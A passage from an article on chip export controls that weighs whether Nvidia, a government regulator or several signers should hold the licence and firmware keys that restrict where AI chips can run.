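These limits mostly rely on the chipmaker to restrain the state, but export controls often require the opposite. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, according to Faisal, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that computers containing its chips were being smuggled there. If Nvidia decided which chips could run, it would risk losing customers whenever it refused a licence. Petrie also sees a conflict of interest, because a chipmaker might approve licences to avoid bad publicity. He would have a regulator decide and the chipmaker only deliver the licences.

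That is a good argument for a government-held licence key but a weaker one for a government-held firmware key, because an official can decide who may use a chip without being able to rewrite its software. However, a chipmaker with sole control of the firmware could sign a version that omits the licence check. The company might choose to do this, or an employee might do it for a bribe.

If firmware needed signatures from both the chipmaker and the government, the chipmaker could not remove the licence check alone, and the government could not install inspection firmware alone. But either one could block a security fix, and the safeguard would fail if the government secretly ordered the chipmaker to sign. Requiring a third signature from another country would make a secret order harder to carry out, but the government would then need foreign consent for every firmware change, including urgent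 fixes for its own data centres.
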